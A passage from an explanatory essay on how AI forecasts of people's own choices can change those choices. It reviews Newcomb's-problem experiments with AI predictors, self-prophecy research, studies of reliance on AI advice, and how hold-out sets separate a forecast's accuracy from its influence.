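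Hellings and Haelermans (2020), in *The effect of providing learning analytics on student behaviour and performance*, came much closer to the student's own case. They offered half of 556 first-year students in a programming course a dashboard that showed their predicted chance of passing, their predicted grade, their progress through the online material, and how they compared with their classmates. A weekly email linked to the dashboard. A student who starts working harder after opening the dashboard may be reacting to the forecast, to her classmates' results, or to the email, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the forecast.

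## Experiments in which nobody is told the prediction

The borrowers and dictators heard their predictions, but a forecast can also change a choice while its content stays secret, if people know that it exists and that something depends on it. Suppose a college has already awarded next year's bursaries to the students its AI predicts will stay, and will announce the names in a month. Our student has a job interview tomorrow. Going cannot take a bursary away from her, but she may feel that going is what a leaver would do, and that leavers don't get bursaries. If she stays at home for that reason, the forecast has changed her behaviour even though she doesn't know what it was.

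### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about a purer version of this situation since Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Neal (2026) describes it in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A person may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined her and guessed what she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. The contents can't change now, and she believes the predictor is usually right.

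One argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so usually find $1 million in it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, they average $900,000, while people who take both boxes average $101,000. This is the reasoning of *evidential decision theory*, which judges an option by what a person should expect given that she takes it. It recommends taking only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

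The other argument is that the million is already either in the box or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. *Causal decision theory*, which counts only what a choice causes, therefore recommends taking both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

Neal argues that causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version of the problem, and that with any predictor that could exist today, the answer is to take both boxes. Such a predictor would sort people into groups and use what each group tends to do, much as the student's AI does. Leaving $1,000 behind doesn't change which group a person is in. The answer changes for an imaginary predictor that simulates a person's thoughts so faithfully that she can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. Her choice may then be the one that fills the box, so under causal decision theory she should take only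 the opaque box.

A survey of philosophers found that 31% inclined towards taking one box in Newcomb's problem and 40% towards taking both, according to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. Other people have usually preferred one box. Of 652 readers who wrote to Scientific American about the problem in 1974, 74% preferred one box. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky falsely told 40 people that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their next choice, and 65% took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* also reports two new studies. Most participants chose one box in the first study and both boxes in the second, which did more to rule out the idea that a choice could affect an earlier prediction. Some people who take one box may therefore have misunderstood the problem.

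### Giving up a sure dollar

In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (later retitled *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*), Naito and Shirado (2026) ran the game for real money with an AI as the predictor. They recruited 1,305 people across four studies. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but not what the AI had predicted or how accurate it was. The researchers had set the AI's answers in advance, so it didn't actually predict anything.

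In Study 1, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B and so gave up the sure dollar. A comparison group of 100 faced the same boxes, but a spinning wheel determined what went into Box B. Only 26 of them gave up the dollar.

Study 2 repeated the comparison with 601 new participants and varied whether they interacted with the system beforehand. Some people in the AI group chatted with a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which asked about the last expensive thing they had bought and about luck and regret. After eight exchanges, it described their personality and said it knew what they would do next, without revealing the prediction. The chat made no measurable difference, as people who saw only the words "AI system" gave up the dollar about as often.

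| Share choosing the one-box option | No prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 26.0% | 41.0% | not tested |
| Study 2, no contact beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% | not tested |
| Study 2, contact beforehand | 15.3% | 42.0% | not tested |
| Study 3, imagined situations | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Pooling the first two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that an AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The share of people who gave it up rose by a smaller factor, about 2.4, from 18% when chance filled the box to about 43% when an AI made the prediction. The paper's statement that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority is too strong, because some of them would have given up the dollar even if chance had filled the box. The AI accounts for roughly 25 people in every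 hundred.

The reported loss of earnings, between 10.7% and 42.9%, follows from the same 43%. Each of these people gets $3 instead of $4 if the AI always predicts one box, and nothing instead of $1 if it always predicts both.

Study 3 used imagined situations with no money at stake. In one, a phone company has already given a discounted plan to customers it predicts will use little data. The participant receives a coupon for free data before she learns whether she was chosen. Claiming the coupon can't affect the company's decision, but it is what a heavy user would do. The other situations involved a job interview and work on a freelancing site. Each of the 303 participants saw one situation with an AI predictor, one with human experts and one with no predictor.

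The human experts had a larger effect than the AI, with an odds ratio of 1.67, so the effect is not peculiar to machines. It may not come from faith in prediction alone, since a participant could suspect that a personnel manager would hear about her other interview and disapprove, even though the description said that the decision was final. Participants are less likely to have a suspicion of this kind about the boxes.

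Participants' beliefs about free will and determinism did not predict who gave up the dollar. This is some evidence against the idea that people respond to predictions in order to feel free, which is central to the model Gorny and colleagues proposed for their dictators. People who knew more about AI and people who liked taking risks were more likely to give up the dollar, but these analyses were exploratory.

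### Whether giving up the dollar is irrational

Naito and Shirado call this effect *predictive binding* and do not regard these participants as irrational. In their view, a person assumes that the AI has foreseen what she expects to do, and she treats her choice as carrying out that expectation. She then compares only two outcomes, and taking one box with $3 in it pays more than taking both boxes with $1 between them.

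This is evidential reasoning, and with these payoffs it favors taking one box only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. If the AI is right with probability R, taking one box is worth 3R dollars on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − R). In Study 2, participants in the two AI groups estimated, on average, that the AI would match their choice 62% and 63% of the time. At 62.5%, one box is worth about $1.88 and both are worth about $2.13, so a participant with average beliefs should have taken both on either theory.

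Some participants presumably had more confidence in the AI than that, and for them giving up the dollar could make evidential sense. If this explained their choice, the people who took one box should have rated the AI as more accurate than the people who took both, but the difference was not statistically significant in either AI group.

Naito and Shirado therefore suggest that people also differ in how closely they tie their actions to what they expect of themselves. They fitted a model in which each choice is a mixture of evidential and causal reasoning. The estimated weight on evidential reasoning was 68% with an AI and 44% with a random device, but the probability that the weight was higher with an AI was only 83%, short of the usual 95%. The choices clearly differed between the groups, but the reason is much less certain.

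The causal argument still seems the better guide in this game. In Hieronymi's terms, the contents of Box B are impervious to the participant's choice, so she should treat them as fixed when she decides. A person who takes one box for evidential reasons has the arithmetic right, but she gives up a dollar for good news about contents she can't change.

Telling her the prediction would probably end the effect. If she heard that the AI had predicted both boxes, she would know that Box B was empty and take the dollar. If she heard that it had predicted one box, she would know that Box B held $4. Neal notes that most people on both sides of the philosophical dispute think one should take both boxes when both are transparent. A disclosed forecast of one box would then be self-defeating, so only a forecast of both would come true.

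Withholding a prediction, then, doesn't always provide a neutral baseline. A forecaster who had studied only the groups with a random device would expect 18% of people to take one box, and would be off by 25 points for people who knew that an AI had made a prediction. An undisclosed forecast for the student could go wrong in the same way if it came from the records of students who didn't know that the college was scoring anyone. The error should be smaller if nothing depends on the score, as when she asks an AI privately about her chances, but Naito and Shirado never tested a prediction without a prize attached.

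### Five rounds against a prediction that never changed

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted and what they had won. The AI predicted one box every time for about half of them and both boxes every time for the rest. Although these predictions never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last.

The published percentages make it possible to work out how many predictions were right in each group:

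| The AI always predicted | Right in round 1 | Right in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One box (100 people) | 53 | 49 |
| Both boxes (101 people) | 49 | 70 |
| Everyone (201 people) | 102 | 119 |

All of the improvement came from people for whom the AI predicted both boxes. In the other group it became slightly less accurate.

Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling dynamic, in which belief in the AI's power to predict changes behaviour until the predictions look right. The payoffs offer a simpler explanation. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone won nothing, while anyone who took both won $1. After winning nothing once or twice, a person has good reason to switch to taking both, no matter why Box B is empty or what she thinks of the AI.

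If people had fully worked out the payoffs, those in the other group should also have moved towards taking both boxes, which would have earned them $4 instead of $3, but they hardly did. Those who took one box won $3 every time and never saw the extra dollar they were missing, and those who took both won $4, so nobody had a disappointing round to learn from. Both groups behaved much like people who repeat a choice that pays and drop one that doesn't.

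The predictions influenced what people chose. By the last round, 70 of 101 people took both boxes when the AI always predicted they would, compared with 51 of 100 when it always predicted the opposite. But the predictions could have had this effect entirely through the money in Box B. They would then be more like the rating of Véliz's job applicant, which comes true because employers act on it, than like the forecast that stops Beth attending lectures because she believes it. A group whose Box B stayed empty for five rounds because of a wheel spin, not a prediction, would help separate the two explanations, but Study 4 had no such group.

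About 31% of the people who always faced an empty box still took only that box in round five, twice the share in Study 2's random groups. Naito and Shirado take this as a sign that people keep trusting the AI after it repeatedly fails. Those who kept choosing one box still rated the AI's accuracy as better than chance. But they didn't know that it never updated its predictions, and a player who thinks it learns may take one box now so that the AI will fill the box in later rounds. Neal excludes repeated play from Newcomb's problem to remove such motives. Such motives might also explain why 52% took one box in the first round, compared with 45% in the matching one-round group of Study 2, although that gap could be due to chance.

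### When people forecast themselves

People can also make the forecast themselves. In one of the experiments that the psychologist Steven Sherman published in 1980, a caller asked some residents of an American town to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity if asked. About 48% said they would. When a different caller later made the request, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not.

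Sherman called such errors of prediction "self-erasing". People had greatly overestimated their own generosity, but making the forecast led them to act more generously. If the 4% is what they would have done without making a forecast, their behaviour moved about three fifths of the way towards it, as in the drift example. The forecast was self-fulfilling but not self-consistent, since it was still 17 points too high.

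In a 1987 paper, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues applied the idea to voting. Just before the 1984 presidential election, they asked some students whether they expected to vote. About 87% of these students voted, compared with about 62% of those they hadn't asked. Researchers began to call this the *self-prophecy effect*, and in 1999 Eric Spangenberg and Greenwald reviewed the evidence and presented asking for a prediction as a way to influence people. Asking costs almost nothing, which made it attractive to people who wanted more voters or blood donors.

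The voting experiment was small, however. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated it with a much larger and more varied group of voters and reported in 2003 that asking people to predict whether they would vote did not raise turnout.

### How large the effect is

Psychologists now study self-predictions together with other questions about future behaviour, under the name *question-behaviour effect*. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests covering about 55,000 people. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials on health, covering about 104,000 people.

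Both reviews measure effects in standard deviations. The last column below converts each effect into the share of people who would act after being asked, assuming half would have acted without being asked.

| Review and studies | Tests | Average effect | Share who act, instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all | 116 | 0.24 | 61% |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 116 plus 18 estimated | 0.15 | 57% |
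| Wood and colleagues, prediction questions | 85 | 0.29 | 63% |
| Wood and colleagues, intention questions | 15 | 0.12 | 55% |
| Miles and colleagues, all | 43 | 0.06 | 53% |
| Miles and colleagues, not preregistered | 37 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Miles and colleagues, preregistered | 6 | −0.02 | 49% |

Small studies here report larger effects than big ones, which is one sign of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. Wood and colleagues estimated that 18 unfavourable tests were missing, and adding them reduced the average from 0.24 to 0.15. The effect was also larger in laboratories (0.38) than in the field (0.17), and it shrank as the time between question and behaviour grew.

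The six preregistered trials in the last row showed no effect on average, and they are the strongest evidence in the table against an effect. Researchers who preregister a trial publish their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. In one of the six, with nearly 40,000 people, giving people a questionnaire before inviting them to screening made no useful difference.

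These trials are an imperfect test of self-prophecy, though, because most used long questionnaires about attitudes, intentions or drinking habits rather than a single request for a prediction. At least two also asked people how much they would regret not acting, and Wood and colleagues found smaller effects in studies with such questions, possibly because people felt manipulated. But the advantage of prediction questions over intention questions is also uncertain. Every study that used only intention questions took place in the field, often with a long wait before the behaviour, and the advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for other differences.

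Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary of the same title, replied to Wood and colleagues that the case for using such questions in public health was limited. The preregistered trials have since strengthened their position. Asking people to forecast their own behaviour can probably increase some easy, socially approved actions by a few percentage points, but it often has no effect. Any increase is usually much smaller than the one Sherman found, from 4% to 31%.

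It is also unclear what causes the effect when it does occur. Sherman thought that people imagine an action when they predict it, then recall the imagined script when they get the chance to act. If so, actions that are easier to imagine should show larger effects, but Wood and colleagues found slightly smaller ones. Another theory is that a prediction reminds people of the gap between what they should do and what they have done, and that they act to relieve the discomfort. But effects were no larger in tests that should have caused more discomfort. A third theory, that the question brings people's existing attitudes to mind, had some support at first, but that support faded when the analysis included other features of the studies.

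### One's own forecast and a machine's

People who forecast their own behaviour usually predict something they approve of, such as voting or giving to charity. For risky or undesirable behaviour, Wood and colleagues found an average effect of −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. An AI has no tendency to predict what the student wants, so it may tell her that she will probably leave when she badly wants to stay. Research on self-prophecy offers little evidence about how she would react.

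The student who answers "Will you finish your degree?" may also be deciding rather than predicting, as people often do when asked such questions. Saying "yes" to another person is close to making a promise, so if she later finishes, she may be keeping her word rather than fulfilling a prophecy. She makes no such promise when an AI predicts that she will finish.

An AI's forecast can also contain information that the student lacks, such as how often similar students leave. Her own forecast contains only what she already knew, though she may not have thought about it until someone asked. She is also unlikely to feel the reactance that made Carol defy the AI, because with her own forecast there is nobody else to prove wrong.

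The experiments also differ in what researchers can control. When people forecast their own behavior, researchers can randomly choose whom to ask, but they can't choose the answer. They learn what people do after making the forecast they were inclined to make, but not what the same people would have done after a different one. When a machine makes the forecast, researchers can also assign the number, which lets them trace out the response function.

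Asking the student for her own estimate before the AI gives its figure may therefore influence her a little, but judging by preregistered trials, the influence is probably too small to be a reason against asking. With her own estimate to compare, she could see how far the AI's figure had moved her.

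## How far people follow AI advice

A forecast can change a person's choice only if they take some notice of it. When half the students are gradual followers, a mistaken forecast of 90% raises the share who leave from 60% to 75%, but when only a tenth are, the share rises to 63%. The experiments with borrowers and dictators are among the few that measure how people respond to forecasts of their own choices, but researchers have often measured how much people rely on AI for other things.

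### Humans or algorithms

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it over a less accurate human, even if they had seen the model do better. By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

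*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, tries to explain why people prefer AI in some studies and humans in others. It combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think that the AI is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63).

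These differences are tendencies, and the ratings of AI and humans overlap a lot. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations in favour of AI means that a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time. With a difference of 0.50 in favour of humans, the human's rating would be higher about 64% of the time.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate estimates for the four combinations of the two conditions. The estimates below leave out eight outliers. Negative numbers mean people preferred humans, and the last column gives the range where about 80% of similar studies should fall.

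| People think AI is more capable | People think personal treatment is needed | Average preference for AI | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

### Forecasts about oneself

A forecast of the student's own choice probably belongs in the second row. She may accept that an AI with hundreds of records predicts who leaves better than her tutor does, and still feel that none of those records is about anyone like her. Jackson Lu, who worked on the meta-analysis, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people want to see themselves as unique and feel that AI can't grasp their personal situations. If so, she will tend to prefer her tutor's forecast, even if she thinks it is less accurate.

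The evidence for that row is thin. It rests on 27 effect sizes from 14 samples, and when the researchers drew the line between high and low ratings differently, the expected range widened to include some preference for AI. There is also a counterexample in medicine, where patients want doctors to treat them as individuals. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed a well-known study that had concluded that people always prefer a human. They found that people did so only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record.

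The findings may also be out of date, because the newest studies in the meta-analysis are from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), another meta-analysis of similar size, found a smaller average preference for humans (0.21 standard deviations). It describes resistance to AI as changing rapidly and often resulting from how researchers study it.

A student who would rather hear from her tutor may still listen to an AI if the tutor isn't there. Often she is choosing between the AI's forecast and her own estimate. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's. This finding is a better reason than the meta-analysis to expect her to hesitate to follow the AI's forecast.

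*Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, a study of made-up predictions about people's investing, gives a reason to expect less resistance. Its 238 participants each rated predictions that supposedly came from AI, astrology and personality psychology.

The estimated validity rating for a favourable AI prediction was 5.10 out of 7. Personality-based predictions scored about the same, and astrological ones scored lower. Participants rated the AI's predictions higher for being personal than for being valid, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people think AI cannot account for their circumstances. But they had just played an investment game that appeared to analyse their decisions, so they had some reason to think the predictions were tailored to them.

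People rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points less valid than favourable ones, whatever the source. That puts the AI's unfavourable predictions at 3.91, just below the middle of the scale. A student who wants her degree may therefore find a forecast that she is "60% likely to leave" much less convincing than one she likes.

People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. This may be partly because each person rated all three kinds of prediction and some people rate everything highly. But people with stronger paranormal beliefs also gave the AI higher ratings, by about 0.4 points for each standard deviation, and enthusiasm for AI had an effect of about the same size. Scores for reflective thinking made no significant difference, but interest in the subject of the prediction did, and a student who asks whether she will leave presumably cares a great deal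 about the answer. The researchers measured only what people believed, not whether they would have invested differently.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Someone may also rely on an AI she has no strong view of, simply because it offers an answer when she has none. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI that the researchers chose because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

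In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
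| 3, money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI answer shown unasked, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, AI answer shown unasked, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

The AI made people less accurate as well as less cautious. With no money at stake, people without it were right 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%. People with the AI must sometimes have given up a correct answer for its wrong one. In experiment 2, people without AI or payment reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and were right 28% of the time. Those figures match well if one reads the confidence scale as a probability. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and people were right 10% of the time.

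Payment made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but it didn't bring back their caution. In experiment 3, the published averages imply that people without AI lost about half a cent per question, while those with AI lost about six cents, so they would have done better to decline every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, so the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Many had probably found AI reliable on other questions, and trusting it on a film they barely remembered was not obviously foolish. The experiments show the harm this trust does when it is misplaced, but not whether the effect is specific to AI, because no group received the same wrong answers from a person or a search engine.

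Still, the effect is strikingly large. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it when moving halfway would serve them better. Here most people seem to have moved the whole way. The fourth experiment is the most relevant to forecasts a person hasn't requested, such as one a college emails to its students. In that experiment the AI's answers appeared automatically, and people relied on them just as heavily.

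### Whether the advice comes first

How much people weigh advice also depends on whether they have already formed a view. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) tested this with clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show. In its final round, two contestants each secretly choose whether to split or steal a prize that averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Nearly all contestants promise to split, but 46% steal.

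People who watched the contestants talk beforehand guessed their choices correctly 53.5% of the time. An algorithm that used their expressions, voices and words, along with facts such as their age and the size of the prize, predicted the choices correctly 65.6% of the time. In the main experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips and estimated each contestant's chance of stealing. For four of the clips, two of the groups saw a flag showing that the algorithm had rated the contestant very likely or very unlikely to steal. One group saw the flag before the clip, and the other after watching it and thinking about a guess.

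| When people saw the flag | Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" clips | Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" clips | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37.4% | 43.7% | 6 |
| After the clip | 36.3% | 52.5% | 16 |
| Before the clip | 26.7% | 64.7% | 38 |

Of the people who saw the algorithm's flags first, 71% said they had followed them or combined them with their own judgment, compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards. A higher opinion of the algorithm doesn't explain the difference, since both groups thought its flags were right about 60% of the time. Both groups also spent about the same time on each clip. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think that people who see a flag first look for evidence in the clip that supports it, while people who already have a view judge the flag against that view.

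The order should make no difference to a consistent reasoner, because the information is the same either way. If the flags and the clips were independent evidence, people who thought the flags about 60% accurate should have shown a gap of roughly 26 points. By that rough standard, people gave the flags too much weight when they saw them first and too little when they saw them afterwards.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also reviewed 13 earlier studies. Advice affected people's decisions in all nine studies where it came first, and had little or no effect in the four where it came later. But the studies differ in many other ways. For example, some of those with later advice involved experienced restaurant inspectors and judges, who might have resisted an algorithm at any stage. The experiment is better evidence because it varied only the timing of the advice.

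This supports the earlier suggestion that the student write down her own estimate before asking for the AI's, but it also shows a possible drawback. Three quarters of the flags were correct, so people gained from following them. When a contestant was flagged as very likely to steal, people who saw the flag before forming a view guessed correctly 60.9% of the time, compared with 46.9% for people who saw it afterwards. Forming a view first protects a person from a bad adviser but makes her slower to learn from a good one. The student has more to gain from forming a view first than a television viewer does, because she can base her estimate on plans and reasons that the AI lacks.

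### Advice about real problems

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers recruited 2,302 British adults, most of whom talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked with it about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

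Some of the three quarters of people who reported following the AI's advice may have done the same thing without it. A woman who already planned to speak to her manager might be told to do so by GPT-4o, and later truthfully report that she followed its advice. The control group can't show how often this happened, because its members were also reporting on advice, about their hobbies. To measure the AI's influence, we would need to know how many people would have taken the same steps without any advice, just as we need the undisclosed forecast to measure a forecast's effect on the student. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, so they can't all have been carrying out existing plans. But they were also reporting on their own behavior, and may have wanted to please the researchers.

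People were not much more cautious about more serious matters. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the share stayed above 60% when the advice itself had large or lasting consequences. Career advice, the topic closest to the student's decision, had the lowest rate of the three topics at 64.8%, compared with 73.0% for health.

Participants were slightly more likely to say they followed GPT-4o's advice when it had access to their questionnaire answers and other details about them (77.7%, compared with 73.6% when it did not). This increase fits Lu's account, since an AI that knows more about someone can treat her more like an individual. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger for chatbots that remember months of conversation.

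Following the advice left people no better off than chatting about hobbies. Those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but the two groups were level by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't, but this was also true of advice about hobbies, so the improvement may reflect who chooses to follow advice. Bad advice is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit, because a filter removed the few messages that might have been harmful. The trial covered a single conversation with one model and can't rule out benefits from longer use, but it suggests that people's willingness to follow an AI's advice is a poor sign that the advice helps them.

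### From facts and advice to one's own choice

In nearly all these experiments, the correct answer was fixed before participants were asked. The colour of a football kit doesn't depend on what a participant says about it, and the *Golden Balls* contestants had made their choices years earlier. The trial of personal advice did concern what people would do, but it tested recommendations, not forecasts. These studies measure how far people follow factual answers or recommendations, not how a forecast of someone's own choice affects that choice.

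People who rely on an AI's answer to a question about a film also all respond in the same way, by giving that answer. A student who relies on a forecast that she will leave may become more likely to leave or, like Asha, go to see her tutor. Even if an experiment established that exactly half of students take notice of such forecasts, the response function could be 0.3 + 0.5p, if they are gradual followers, or 0.8 − 0.5p, if they are gradual contrarians. A quiz also gives people little cause for reactance, because being told the colour of a turtle in a cartoon doesn't threaten anyone's freedom.

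The effect of timing probably carries over to forecasts of a person's own choices. It depends on whether the person already has a view when the advice arrives, and a student can be as unsure of her own future as of a stranger's honesty. The effect also fits the anchoring that Bauer and Gill suggested for borrowers who heard a private prediction. People's reluctance to believe unwelcome predictions should carry over too, since the study that found it used predictions about the participants themselves.

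It is harder to say whether a forecast would make a student unwilling to say "I don't know". If she only lacks information about her chances, a confident number may well replace her doubt, as it did for the film questions. But "I don't know whether I'll leave" can also mean that she hasn't decided, and she would still have to decide after seeing the number. In Hieronymi's example, a woman accepts her friend's prediction that she will adopt, yet goes on deliberating. This shows that someone can give up the first kind of uncertainty and keep the second. No experiment has yet measured the two separately.

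The ways people correct misplaced trust may work less well for forecasts of their own choices. Payment for accuracy made people more careful about film trivia, but a student who wanted above all to be right about whether she would leave could make her answer true. People also learn from an AI's record. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical runs of successes and failures and told them the runs came from an AI, a human forecaster or dice. A better record made people more willing to rely on the AI's next prediction, but the effect was smaller than for the human forecaster.

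Unlike the participants in that experiment, students can affect the record of an AI that forecasts their choices. When half of the students are gradual followers, 80% leave after hearing that they are certain to. If more students come to trust the AI because of that record, until four fifths are followers, 92% will leave. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people lost confidence in a forecaster after seeing its mistakes, but by trusting the AI, these students would prevent most of the mistakes that might have warned them.

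## What the record of systems in use can show

A developer testing an AI's forecasts will naturally compare them with what people went on to do. If those people heard the forecasts, the results reflect both the AI's ability to predict their choices and the forecasts' influence on those choices.

### How influence hides an error

Take a college where 40% of students leave if they hear no forecast. Because of a fault, its AI tells them all that they have an 80% chance of leaving. Half of them are gradual followers, who leave with the probability they hear, and the rest ignore forecasts. The share who leave is then

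0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%.

The forecast was 40 points higher than the share of these students who would have left without hearing it. Hearing it caused another 20 students in every hundred to leave, so comparing the forecast with the outcome shows an error of only 20 points. If a share w of students follow the forecast, the observed error is 1 − w times the original one.

| Share who follow the forecast | Share who leave after hearing 80% | Error visible in the record |
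|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40 points |
| A quarter | 50% | 30 points |
| Half | 60% | 20 points |
| Three quarters | 70% | 10 points |
| All | 80% | none |

In the last row, the forecast matches the outcome perfectly, but only because hearing it doubled the number of students who leave. A calibrated forecast may fail to distinguish one student from another and still be right about the overall rate. Before the students heard this forecast, it was wrong about the overall rate too.

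The college can't work out the AI's effect from the outcome either. It knows that the AI announced 80% and that 60% left. The AI could have caused none of those departures, if nobody followed forecasts and 60% were going to leave anyway, or all of them, if three quarters followed forecasts and nobody was otherwise going to leave.

An accurate forecast can also appear wrong because people act on it. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, give the example of QRISK3, a model that estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins, and if they work, fewer of these patients fall ill than the model predicted. If developers then retrain the model on these results, it will underestimate the risk for similar patients. The same could happen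 at the college. Suppose a correct forecast of 40% prompts students to get help, and only 25% leave. An AI retrained on that year's results would forecast 25%, giving the next students a weaker warning because the first one had prompted students to get help.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a medical model can harm a group of patients and still have good *discrimination*, meaning it gives higher scores to the people who do worse. The same could happen if a college ended tutorials for students with high predicted risks of leaving. More of them would leave, so the predictions would look very accurate.

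The paper also argues that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it is useless for their decisions because it has changed nothing. That is a fair criticism of a tool meant to improve patients' health. But a student deciding whether to pay a deposit on a room may want an accurate forecast that doesn't change her chances.

### Withholding the forecast at random

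To separate a forecast's accuracy from its effect, the college can have the AI store a forecast for every student, then choose at random which students hear theirs. Among students whose stored forecast is an 80% chance of leaving, 40% of those who don't hear it leave, compared with 60% of those who do. The forecast is therefore 40 points too high for students who don't hear it, and hearing it raises the share who leave by 20 points. The AI has to store the forecasts nobody hears so that the college can compare students who had the same forecast.

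With about 95 students in each group, the college would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If it wanted to withhold the forecast from only one student in ten, it would need about 52 students who weren't told their forecast and 470 who were. If only an eighth of students followed the forecast, the gap would be just 5 points, and the college would need about 1,500 students in each group, all with forecasts of about 80%.

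Medical researchers call the people who receive no score a *hold-out set*, and use them mainly to update the model. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that this is the most principled method when nobody knows how the underlying risks are changing. Scores influence outcomes among the people who receive them, and outcomes from before the model came into use gradually go out of date.

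The comparison measures only the net effect, so opposite reactions can cancel out. Suppose the undisclosed forecast is 50%, the AI announces 80%, and half the students are gradual followers and half are gradual contrarians. Then 80% of the followers and 20% of the contrarians leave, which is 50% overall. Students who heard nothing leave at the same rate, so the forecast appears to have had no effect, although it changed every listener's chance of leaving by 30 points. A questionnaire on reactance, given before the forecast, might help the college tell the two groups apart.

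Withholding a forecast also reveals the response to only one number, so it is less informative than the random forecasts that Kim and Perdomo's method needs. But nobody has to tell a student a number they themselves don't believe.

### Who goes without

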